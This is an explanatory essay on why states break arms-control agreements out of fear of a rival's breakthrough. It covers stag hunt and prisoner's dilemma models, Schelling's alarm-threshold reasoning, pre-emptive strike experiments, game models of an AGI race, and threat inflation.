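# Breaking an Agreement for Fear of a Rival's Breakthrough

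## Breaking an agreement for gain and breaking it out of fear

Governments sometimes agree to limit a technology by promising not to build a weapon, not to test it, or not to take a line of research past a certain point. Each keeps the promise as long as the other does. A government may break such an agreement because it sees a chance to get ahead. It may also break one it would rather keep, because it believes the other side is about to get ahead. Scholars of international relations have argued since the early Cold War about how much conflict that fear explains.

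Suppose a president negotiated such a treaty and wants it to outlast her term. Her intelligence chief tells her that a rival signatory is probably four months from a working weapon that her country cannot defend against. The evidence is a series of equipment purchases and one source of uncertain reliability. She has no use for the weapon herself. Restarting her own programme would destroy the treaty for nothing if the report is wrong, but waiting may leave her with no say in what follows if it is right.

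Her treaty is a case of *restraint*, which means not developing or using a capability for as long as the rival also holds back, whether under a treaty or by tacit understanding. Abandoning restraint, openly or in secret, is *defection*. She fears a *decisive capability*, one that would let its owner disarm the other side or dictate terms to it. A *breakthrough* is the step by which a state acquires such a capability, or by which others come to believe it has. If she restarted the programme, that would be a *defensive defection*, since she would prefer that both sides hold back and would act only for fear of being the one side that does. A state commits an *opportunistic defection* when it expects to do better by defecting than it would under mutual restraint.

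The distinction between gain and fear goes back at least to Thucydides, who named fear, honour and interest as motives for war. Hobbes wrote that men invade for gain, for safety and for reputation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) cite both writers in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of how imperfect information causes conflict. Outsiders find it hard to tell gain from fear, because a restarted weapons programme has the same laboratories and budget lines in either case. Two simple games help to separate the two motives.

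### Two payoff tables

In both games, states A and B each choose to hold back or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to defect while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

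Defecting gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B defects. A is therefore better off defecting whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 2, when they could have had 3 by holding back. Learning B's intentions would not change A's choice, because A gains by defecting even if it trusts B to hold back.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a smaller animal alone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the story to arms control. Each state's first choice is for both to disarm, its second is to be the only one armed, its third is an arms race, and its last is to be unarmed against an armed rival.

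| Stag hunt | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the top two ranks are swapped. A no longer has a reason to defect if B holds back, because defecting would give it 3 instead of 4. But if A expects B to defect, it still does better by defecting, which gives it 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual defection, and which one the states reach depends on what each believes about the other. The president is in this kind of game, called a stag hunt, and the intelligence report matters to her because it bears on what she believes about the other state.

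*The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) quantifies the two motives. "Fear" is what a player gains by defecting when the other defects, and "greed" is what it gains by defecting when the other holds back, each divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Both terms describe payoffs rather than emotions, so a calm government can score high on fear. In the prisoner's dilemma above, fear and greed are both one third. In the stag hunt, fear is still one third, but greed is minus one third.

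Both sides in a stag hunt rank mutual restraint first, but each may still have reason to expect the other to defect. Jervis wrote that the other party may not understand the situation, may fail to control an impulse, or may doubt someone else in the group. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have a reason to expect the one who voiced it to defect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this doubt by supposing that each player might face a "bad type" that always defects. Once either player thinks this likely enough, both defect, even if neither is a bad type. By the same logic, the president has an *alarm threshold*, the probability of a rival's breakthrough above which defection looks better to her than restraint.

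Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 in which an official reasons this way. The official considered a British railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, and a possible Russian one. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would be no worse off than before, apart from having spent a good deal of money. The official therefore favoured building, but did not mention that neither side might build, which is the best outcome in a stag hunt.

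Such tables leave out a lot. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. The games are better for distinguishing motives than for predicting what a particular government will do. Governments and their critics often disagree about which game applies.

The argument over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a current example. Critics of a moratorium hold that racing is the dominant strategy, because a United States that stopped alone would fall behind China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true in only some cases. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how much harm states think a loss of control would do. If they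 think the harm would be small relative to the prize, a race is the only stable outcome. If they think it would be greater, they can end up in what the paper calls a "Trust" world, where both prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone. If they think it would be greater still, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

### The security dilemma

The stag hunt takes each side's suspicion as given, but much of that suspicion comes from the other side's search for safety. A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. As Jervis observed, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States have few such measures. Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet,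 the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about the German fleet, but he overlooked the threat that the British fleet posed to Germany.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is driven most strongly by how much a state would lose if it held back while the other defected. A state that could absorb a betrayal can wait and respond to what the other does, but one that a single blow could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. American officials and scientists disagreed about how much the country could withstand when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates answered: "If we let the Russians get the super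 first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." A decisive capability is the extreme case because it leaves the loser no margin of safety.

Statesmen who do not see the dilemma make it worse. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should recall the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt.

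A frightened government's options also depend on how soon it expects the harm to come. *Pre-emptive action* is acting first because the rival's move seems imminent. *Preventive action* is acting now because the rival will probably be stronger later. The Royal Australian Air Force similarly distinguishes pre-emptive air strikes, which respond to an obvious threat of attack, from preventive ones, which stop an adversary from acquiring the means to attack. A government that believes its rival is fuelling missiles has hours to decide, while one that expects a rival laboratory to succeed next year has time to ask for an inspection, negotiate or prepare a defence. Bismarck called preventive war suicide from fear of death, yet he also said that no government would let the enemy choose the moment for a war it regarded as inevitable.

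Anything the president does about a weapon four months from completion is preventive. But if the weapon would disarm her country on the day it works, its completion and the attack become hard to tell apart, and the last weeks before completion will feel to her like a pre-emptive crisis.

### Why the motive matters for the design of an agreement

Agreements commonly rely on penalties, such as sanctions or retaliation in kind, to deter violations. Some arithmetic on the tables shows which violations a penalty can deter. Suppose the ranks are payoffs, except that holding back alone scores −100 instead of 1, since facing a decisive capability is far worse than an arms race. Suppose also that every defector is fined 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a partner who holds back now brings 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, so it no longer pays. But a state that expects its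 partner to defect gets 0.5 by defecting and −100 by holding back, so it still defects. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Deterring the state that expects defection would take a fine above 102, and a treaty can seldom impose a penalty worse than what a government already expects from its rival.

Penalties can reduce fear indirectly by making the rival less likely to cheat for gain, but they don't have this effect when the rival is frightened too. Jervis argued that unless a state can make deadlock the worst outcome for the other side, coercion will probably fail in the short run, and in the long run it will convince the other side that the state is aggressive. Frightened parties need earlier warning of betrayal, which inspection provides, and a smaller loss if it happens, which they can achieve by dividing one large bargain into many small ones. Around 1960 some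 American analysts went further and argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if the Soviets hardened their missiles against attack.

It is hard to know whether a rival is greedy or insecure. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for facing a greedy state is to deter it, but that with an insecure state "the solution is not so simple". In the 1930s, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and conciliation helped to bring on the disaster they hoped to avoid. Many states are not clearly one kind or the other, and Glaser had earlier criticised the standard models for overlooking states that are both. Germany in 1914 may have been one, since its leaders saw war as the best way both to expand and to keep what they had.

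Laboratory experiments give designers of agreements little guidance on whether the desire for gain or fear is the greater obstacle. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants. The two main experiments separately varied the loss from cooperating with a defector, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and the gain from cooperating together. The potential loss had no systematic effect on cooperation. Temptation reduced cooperation only when the same people played several games, while the joint gain increased it throughout. A 2018 meta-analysis by Friederike Mengel found that the potential loss affected cooperation and temptation did not, but that result disappeared when Gächter and colleagues included only games that met the strict definition of a prisoner's dilemma.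 The players risked only some earnings, and none played a stag hunt, so neither result transfers easily to a government that fears ruin.

In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) simulated organisations that copy their most successful neighbours, and found that a temporary reduction in fear could permanently change the level of cooperation.

### What a frightened state can do

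The president can break the agreement in at least five ways, which differ in what the rival sees and in what happens to its programme.

- **Race openly.** She restarts the programme and lets the rival know. That may discourage the rival from pressing on, or give it the same fright that she has had.
- **Cheat in secret.** She keeps the treaty in public and builds out of sight. The treaty survives for a while, but a hidden programme deters nobody, and its discovery would confirm the rival's worst suspicions.
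- **Withdraw.** She gives notice under the treaty's exit clause. This can be entirely lawful and need not involve building anything, though it may end the inspections that told her what the rival was doing.
- **Sabotage.** Her agencies damage the rival's programme, for instance through a cyberattack or faulty components. Her own laboratories can stay closed.
- **Attack.** Her forces destroy the programme openly, as a preventive or a pre-emptive strike.

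A leader who races or cheats abandons her own restraint, and one who withdraws from the agreement ends her promise of restraint. If she sabotages or attacks the rival's capability, she may or may not build one herself. Evidence about one course is therefore weak evidence about another. A leader who would approve a secret research programme as insurance might never consider bombing a laboratory. She might also do none of the five, and instead demand an inspection, put her forces on alert, or wait for a second source.

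### Three views of the motive

One view holds that fear alone can end an agreement that both governments want to keep, because each has to act on what the other might do. Sceptics reply that the fear is usually exaggerated and serves other motives, such as a military service's budget or an ambition to get ahead that predates the warning. Others think the fear is often justified, because rivals do sometimes cheat or come close to a breakthrough, and a government that insists on proof may get it too late.

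Formal theory does not settle the choice among them. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's one-shot model, tragic spirals between states that want only security are likely to make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when the game repeats and neither side knows what the other has observed, tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misreading any single move approaches zero.

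The three views differ largely over questions of fact. The first is whether the fear is sincere, which is hard to establish even with archives open. Historians still argue over whether Soviet leaders believed the warnings of nuclear attack that their own intelligence alert, RYAN, produced in the early 1980s. The second is whether states act on sincere fear, and by which of the five courses. The third is whether anyone can calm the fear once it has taken hold, since an honest reassurance and a deceptive one may sound exactly alike to the government receiving them.

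## The view that fear alone can end restraint

While working on nuclear strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling put the argument that fear alone can end restraint into its standard form. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the American policy research institute RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

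"The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960), opens with a homeowner who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may fire first because he thinks that the homeowner is about to shoot, or that the homeowner expects him to shoot. Rival states with an incentive to strike first are in the same position. Each side's temptation to strike is too small to act on by itself, but each also has to consider how tempted the other is, and how tempted the other thinks it is. The chain of reasoning ends, in Schelling's words, "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must."

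Schelling noticed that business partners can face the same problem if each suspects the other of planning to run off with the joint assets. This is a closer parallel to an arms agreement, because the partners start with something both want to keep.

### The alarm threshold

The president with the uncertain intelligence report has two choices, and the rival is either holding back or about to achieve a breakthrough. The table gives her loss in each case, compared with mutual restraint.

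| | Rival holds back | Rival breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| **She holds back** | 0 | L |
| **She defects** | c | l |

Here c is the cost of wrecking a treaty that the rival was keeping, L is the loss if the breakthrough catches her restrained, and l is the smaller loss if she has already restarted her own programme. Let p be the probability of the breakthrough. Holding back then has an expected loss of pL, and defecting has an expected loss of (1 − p)c + pl. Defecting is better when

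p > c / (c + L − l).

The right-hand side is her alarm threshold. If c is 10, L is 100 and l is 40, the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. If a breakthrough would be ten times as damaging, so that L is 1,000 and l is 400, the threshold falls to 10/610, or under 2%. In both cases, she gains nothing by defecting against a restrained rival. If she did, c would be negative and she would defect whatever she believed, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

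Schelling states the same criterion as odds in a footnote. A player should attack when the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. With the first set of numbers, those losses are 10 and 60, so any odds above one to six are enough.

The difference between L and l is the damage that defecting would prevent, and the larger it is, the lower the threshold. A catastrophe that she could do nothing about would give her no reason to defect. If the rival is four months from a working weapon and her own programme would need two years, l may be 95 rather than 40, and the threshold rises to 67%. Anyone urging her to restart the programme therefore has to show both that the danger is great and that restarting would help in time. Inspection, defences and other measures that change these quantities can also raise the threshold.

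Now suppose that her intelligence service detects 80% of real preparations but also raises the alarm in 20% of cases where the rival is preparing nothing. Before any warning, she puts the chance of a breakthrough at 5%. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be preparing in 50, and the service would raise the alarm in 40 of those and in 190 of the other 950. An alarm therefore raises her estimate from 5% to 17% (40 of 230). That is above her threshold of 14%, so she defects, although about five in six such alarms are false. Her choice is reasonable because, after an alarm, defecting has an expected loss of 15.2 and holding back has one of 17.4.

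With the larger stakes, she would defect even without an alarm, because her 5% estimate is already above the 1.6% threshold. She would hold back only if a good warning service reported nothing, which would lower her estimate to 1.3%, just below the threshold. If the service detected only 70% of real preparations, a report of nothing would lower her estimate only to 1.9%, and she would still defect.

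### How the fear spreads

So far the rival has defected with a fixed probability, but it has a threshold too and may defect because it fears that she will. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears would reinforce each other, and in his first model they did not. He gave each player a payoff of 1 for mutual restraint, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 for a simultaneous attack. He also gave each a known probability of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that probability is 20% on both sides, the expected payoff is 0.64 for holding back and 0.4 for attacking, so both players hold back. Once it exceeds 50% on either side, the other player attacks in self-defence, and both end up attacking. Fear of the other's fear adds nothing in this model, because the known probabilities alone determine whether anyone chooses to attack.

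The spiral appears when players respond by degrees. A frightened homeowner's hand shakes more, the burglar sees it, and each becomes more likely to fire. A government can respond by degrees without panicking if it relies on an imperfect warning system. Schelling's example is a system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise will accept weaker evidence of attack, which makes it more likely to attack because of a seagull. Its rival then has more to fear and loosens its own criteria, so the danger to both grows even though neither has decided to attack.

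Schelling assumed that each player knew the other's basic probability of attacking. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) instead assumed that each government knows its own cost of arming, including political and moral costs as well as money, but not its rival's. Nearly all governments in the model would like both sides to stay unarmed, but a few would arm whatever the other did. A government with a very low cost of arming will therefore arm because its rival might be one of those few. A government with a slightly higher cost then has to fear both groups, so it arms too, and the same reasoning extends to governments with still higher costs.

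An example with the threshold formula shows how far this can go. Suppose that 5% of states always defect. The rest have private values of c spread evenly between 0 and 40, and treat a rival's defection as the danger to guard against. The table shows the share of states that would defect after each round of reasoning, with each round taking account of the one before.

| Round of reasoning | L − l = 60 | L − l = 20 |
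|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 53% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 10.1% |
| Eventually | 100% | 10.7% |

In the middle column, a state with a typical cost of 20 would defect only if it put the chance of its rival's defection at more than 25%. Only 5% of states are aggressive, which is well below that threshold, but the state also has to count the states that those 5% frighten, and the states that those frighten in turn. It defects by the third round, and every other state does by the fourth. In the right-hand column, being caught restrained does less harm, so each round adds fewer defectors than the last and the process settles near 11%. Restraint there still depends on what states expect, because if some shock persuaded them all that the chance of defection was above about 47%, the same reasoning would lead every state to defect.

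Baliga and Sjöström give the general condition for complete unravelling, in which the only equilibrium is one where everybody arms. The condition is that, for every possible cost of arming, the share of governments with a lower cost, multiplied by the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, is at least as large as that cost. The result holds however small the share of governments that would arm whatever their rivals did. Governments in this model cannot escape the spiral even though they understand it perfectly, whereas Jervis had attributed such spirals partly to statesmen who did not understand them.

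Their argument requires only the possibility that a rival is greedy. It also requires each government to be quite uncertain about what arming would cost the other. If each knew this roughly, there would be too few low-cost governments to spread the fear to those with higher costs, and mutual restraint could survive. If one government's preferences were common knowledge, the chain of fear could not start. In an earlier model by Kydd, states are either greedy or security-seeking. Security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough, because there are no intermediate types to spread the fear.

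Baliga and Sjöström show that talk before governments choose whether to arm can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, provided that governments bent on arming are rare enough. This holds even though every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. They point out that an arms control treaty is itself only talk, since no world court can enforce it.

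The result depends on three kinds of government sending messages for different reasons. A very tough government intends to arm and says "Dove" to keep its rival unarmed. A normal government has a high cost of arming and says "Dove" sincerely. A fairly tough government will do whatever it expects its rival to do, so it says "Hawk" to find out what that will be. If both say "Hawk", neither arms, since each has revealed that it is willing to match restraint. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", normal governments hold back and very tough ones arm. Fear had spread from the few aggressors to the peaceable majority through the fairly tough governments. Once these governments say "Hawk", they are no longer among those saying "Dove", and normal governments can trust one another.

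Baliga and Sjöström compare these strategies with some historical cases. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 as a sincere dove. Hitler, an insincere one, signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. Reagan talked like a hawk and later concluded successful arms control agreements. They chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The 1935 accord also shows a drawback of the solution, since a normal government that trusts every dove will sometimes trust an insincere one. If that mistake would be ruinous, trust makes sense only when aggressors are very rare. Talk also can't stop a spiral that comes from faulty warning systems, because the seagull problem remains even when both sides are sincere.

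### Pre-emptive and predatory motives

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate two motives for attack, predatory and pre-emptive, and show when each matters. In each period of their game, two groups choose between peace and a surprise attack, and any attack ends the peace for good. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a neighbour that is certain to stay peaceful, and the pre-emptive motive is the gain from attacking one that is certain to attack. These correspond to the "greed" and "fear" that Valencia-Romero and Grogan measured.

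Suppose that lasting peace is worth 100 to each group, a successful surprise attack 80, a simultaneous attack 30, and being taken by surprise 0. A group would be 20 worse off attacking a peaceful neighbour than keeping the peace, so neither has a predatory motive. It would be 30 better off attacking an aggressive neighbour than being taken by surprise. If both groups know all this, peace can last indefinitely, because neither expects an attack and so neither has a reason to strike first.

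Chassang and Padro i Miquel then make one small change: the groups no longer agree exactly on how much peace is worth. Each has its own slightly imperfect estimate and attacks if that estimate falls below a threshold. A group whose estimate is at the threshold cannot tell whether its neighbour's is just above or just below, so it has to treat an attack as about as likely as not. At even odds, it attacks, because it would lose 30 by failing to meet an attack but only 20 by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Peace therefore collapses, even as the errors in the estimates become vanishingly small.

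Restraint between equals survives this kind of uncertainty only if the alarm threshold is above 50%. Here it is 20/50, or 40%. The president's threshold of 14% is far below that, so on this model her treaty should have ended before she received the report. Because the condition is so strict, it is more useful for showing which payoffs matter than for predicting when treaties will end.

Separating the two motives also explains why a more destructive weapon can have opposite effects. It makes war worse for the attacker, which weakens the predatory motive, but it may also make a surprise attack worse for the victim, which strengthens the pre-emptive one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons typically deter, while weapons of intermediate power may make conflict more likely. They also find that unequal strength can make peace easier, since the stronger group has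 little to fear and the weaker one has little to gain by striking first. But the weaker group must still be strong enough to make conquest unattractive.

### Laboratory tests

All these models assume that people who gain nothing by striking will strike if they are afraid enough. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, tested this with a game in which striking first brings no profit. They paired the participants and gave each 1,500 yen. For a limited time, either player could press a button. If neither did, both kept the full sum. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen and ended with 1,400, while the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike back.

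Almost half of the participants pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two players could press it, so that player had nothing to fear. Just one participant in 26 did. Spite would have produced attacks in both versions, so the difference suggests that fear caused the attacks in the first.

*The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on the same experiments, describes staying passive as the choice that maximises a player's benefit. That is true only for a player who expects few others to strike. If both players go for the button and are equally fast, each has an even chance of being first, so a player who tries to strike expects to lose 550 yen, rather than the 1,000 lost by staying passive. The alarm threshold is then 100/(100 + 1,000 − 550), or 18%. Almost half of the players struck, so those who feared an attack had good reason to strike first.

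A replication, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), gave 176 students at Hokkaido University a smaller stake of 1,000 yen and reduced the victim's loss to 500. By the same arithmetic, these payoffs raise the threshold to 33%. The instructions also avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". Only 19.3% of players struck, so striking lost them money on average. The experimenters had also divided the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players struck members of their own group and the other group equally often, which suggests that they were reacting to the other player's ability to hurt them rather than to dislike of outsiders.

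*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* reports a later experiment with a less clear result. When both players could strike, 57% did, but 32% also struck when the other player was powerless. Something besides fear motivated the strikes against powerless players. The experimenters then added a blue button for players who wanted only to protect themselves. Among players who faced a threat, 46% chose this button and only 13% still chose to strike. Many players in the original game had apparently struck because they had no gentler way to protect themselves.

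In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, faced much lower payoffs afterwards and could no longer retaliate. Four versions of the game separated the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could reduce hostility. Their players were guarding against spiteful opponents who were almost absent from the experiment, much as the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model guard against a rare aggressor. *Preemptive Strikes*, a separate set of experiments, found that people struck more often when the risk of being attacked was raised, and that a loss of hope explained part of the effect.

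Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017), in *War or Peace?*, brought real national rivalries into the game. They recruited 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students and showed each the flag of the other player's country. An American could keep 14 dollars if nobody struck, or 12 after striking first, which left the victim with nothing. Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. The strikes were mainly defensive, and students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive were more likely to strike.

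These experiments can show that the ability to do harm is enough to make some people attack, even when they gain nothing by it. That is hard to learn from history, where fear and ambition usually occur together. The experiments cannot show how often governments behave this way. The share of players who struck ranged from 19% to 57% with modest changes in design, and there is no reason to think any of these figures applies to governments. The players had seconds to decide, could not talk to each other and could not check what the other was doing, whereas a president has advisers, inspectors and usually some weeks to decide. But a president also risks far more than 1,000 yen, and the threshold formula implies that higher stakes can make a careful person quicker to act.

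Jing and colleagues see little reason to believe that foreign policy elites are immune to this psychology. They add that leaders have to respond to a frightened public and that a nervous local commander can start a conflict. But groups don't always behave as researchers expect. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) tested both individuals and groups. They expected people to strike most often when they faced a group, because groups seem more threatening, but three-person groups facing a single individual attacked most often.

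The button is also a poor model of defections that leave a rival free to respond, such as restarting a weapons programme. Pressing it disables the other player, as a successful act of sabotage or an air strike might. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) more closely matches the fear of a future breakthrough. Its players bargained while one of them grew stronger, and the declining player could accept an offer or fight before the balance shifted. Fights were less common when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit to a future offer, as one would expect if the declining player feared what the other would do with its strength.

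### Models of a race to general AI

RAND has published two game theory models of a race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one will build AGI. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win, and if only one accelerates, it is more likely to win. Acceleration by either country also does the same expected harm to both, because the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

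The outcome depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds this shared harm. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 20% of the difference of 80, or 16. If the shared harm is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 30, the game is a stag hunt, because accelerating alone leaves a country worse off. But once one country has accelerated, both face the harm anyway, so accelerating only improves the other's chance of being first.

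In that second case, fear is the only obstacle to restraint. A country that accelerates by mistake loses 14, and one that wrongly holds back loses 16, so the alarm threshold is 14/30, or 47%. With a shared cost of 60, the threshold rises to 73%. Fear of the technology therefore makes countries less willing to accelerate out of fear of each other. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If it added some, joining the race would be less attractive and the threshold would be even higher.

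Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Where the prize outweighs the shared cost, the countries can sustain restraint if it brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive, those returns count for less and the prize counts for more. Such an agreement would be hardest to sustain when both countries thought a breakthrough was near.

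In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The basic model is weak evidence that fear alone can end restraint, because sabotage is already the best policy at the start.

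The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, published in May 2026, shows more precisely when fear replaces gain as the motive for racing. A state receives 1 if it wins the race to superintelligence safely, and less if its rival does. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss measured in multiples of the value of winning. When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% in the version of the model with the least technological uncertainty.

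With these payoffs, a mutual pause becomes stable in the model once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above about 8.9 times, the fear of pausing alone no longer matters. Between those two levels, the alarm threshold is 21% if the harm is twice the value of winning and 69% if it is four times.

Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a head start then has less effect on who wins. Reducing the winner's advantage to 70% of the prize lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9. In both cases, a moratorium becomes possible at a lower level of fear of the technology.

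A large gap between the states creates a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the prize, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". The laggard defects for gain, not out of fear of a rival that has stopped, so reassuring it would not help.

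Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about loss of control is rising, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. But their model assumes that both states expect the same harm from loss of control, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. Suppose two governments are equally capable, but one thinks the harm would be four times the value of winning and the other thinks it would be no greater than that value. The less worried government would race in any case. The more worried one would much prefer that both pause, but if it knew what its rival believed, it would race too.

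## The view that the fear is usually exaggerated and serves other motives

Sceptics about the fear of breakthroughs begin with the people who estimate how likely a breakthrough is. Even a president who knows her alarm threshold needs that estimate, and she gets it from intelligence officers, generals, scientists and political allies, many of whom would gain something if she took the danger seriously.

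Sceptics argue that warnings of a rival's breakthrough tend to come from those who benefit from them, such as an air force that wants a new missile or a senator who wants to be president. A president who believes such a warning is sincerely afraid, but of an exaggerated danger. Sceptics also argue that leaders who have already decided to build or attack for gain present the decision as defence, because fear persuades people whom their real reasons would not.

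Most of the cases cited for this view are American. The United States has declassified far more of its intelligence estimates than its rivals have, so the cases do not show that Americans exaggerate more than others.

### What counts as threat inflation

*Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as greater or nearer than the evidence supports. Thrall and Cramer, the political scientists who edited the essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, describe it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify, though they add that several of their contributors find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that the word "attempt" excludes analysts who honestly believe their overestimates. Another is that nobody has the disinterested analysis for comparison when the warning is given.

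Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gets round the second difficulty by looking for four signs in the claims themselves:

- They go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- They assume the worst on several unrelated questions at once. Honest mistakes should fall in both directions.
- Officials accept alarming intelligence on weaker evidence than they demand of reassuring intelligence.
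- The reasoning is circular. The administration of George W. Bush treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Thrall and Cramer's collection compares four explanations for threat inflation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism. Realists point out that a state unsure about its rival has some reason to assume the worst. Psychologists look for errors of judgement, and constructivists for shared ideas about who counts as an enemy. Sceptics rely mainly on the domestic politics explanation, the only one that attributes the exaggeration to someone's interests.

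### How a warning grows

Nearly all the evidence about a rival's weapons laboratory is secret, so the officials who hold it can choose what the public sees. Kaufmann describes how the Bush administration publicised intelligence that favoured war with Iraq and suppressed intelligence that did not. Independent experts could object, but the presidency's authority in foreign policy gave the administration's claims more weight, whatever the quality of the evidence.

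Gaps in the evidence leave room for worst-case assumptions. Analysts usually know more about what a rival could build than about what it has decided to build, and an estimate of its capabilities is easily mistaken for an estimate of its plans. Analysts may also treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the rival is hiding something.

Threat assessments also affect budgets. Greg Thielmann, a former American intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the government often hires companies to assess foreign missile defences that those same companies could win contracts to overcome. Rivals can add to the exaggeration by boasting when they want other states to fear them. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes the American habit of exaggerating threats to the country's power, which allows leaders to adopt ambitious foreign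 policies that they then have to sell to the public.

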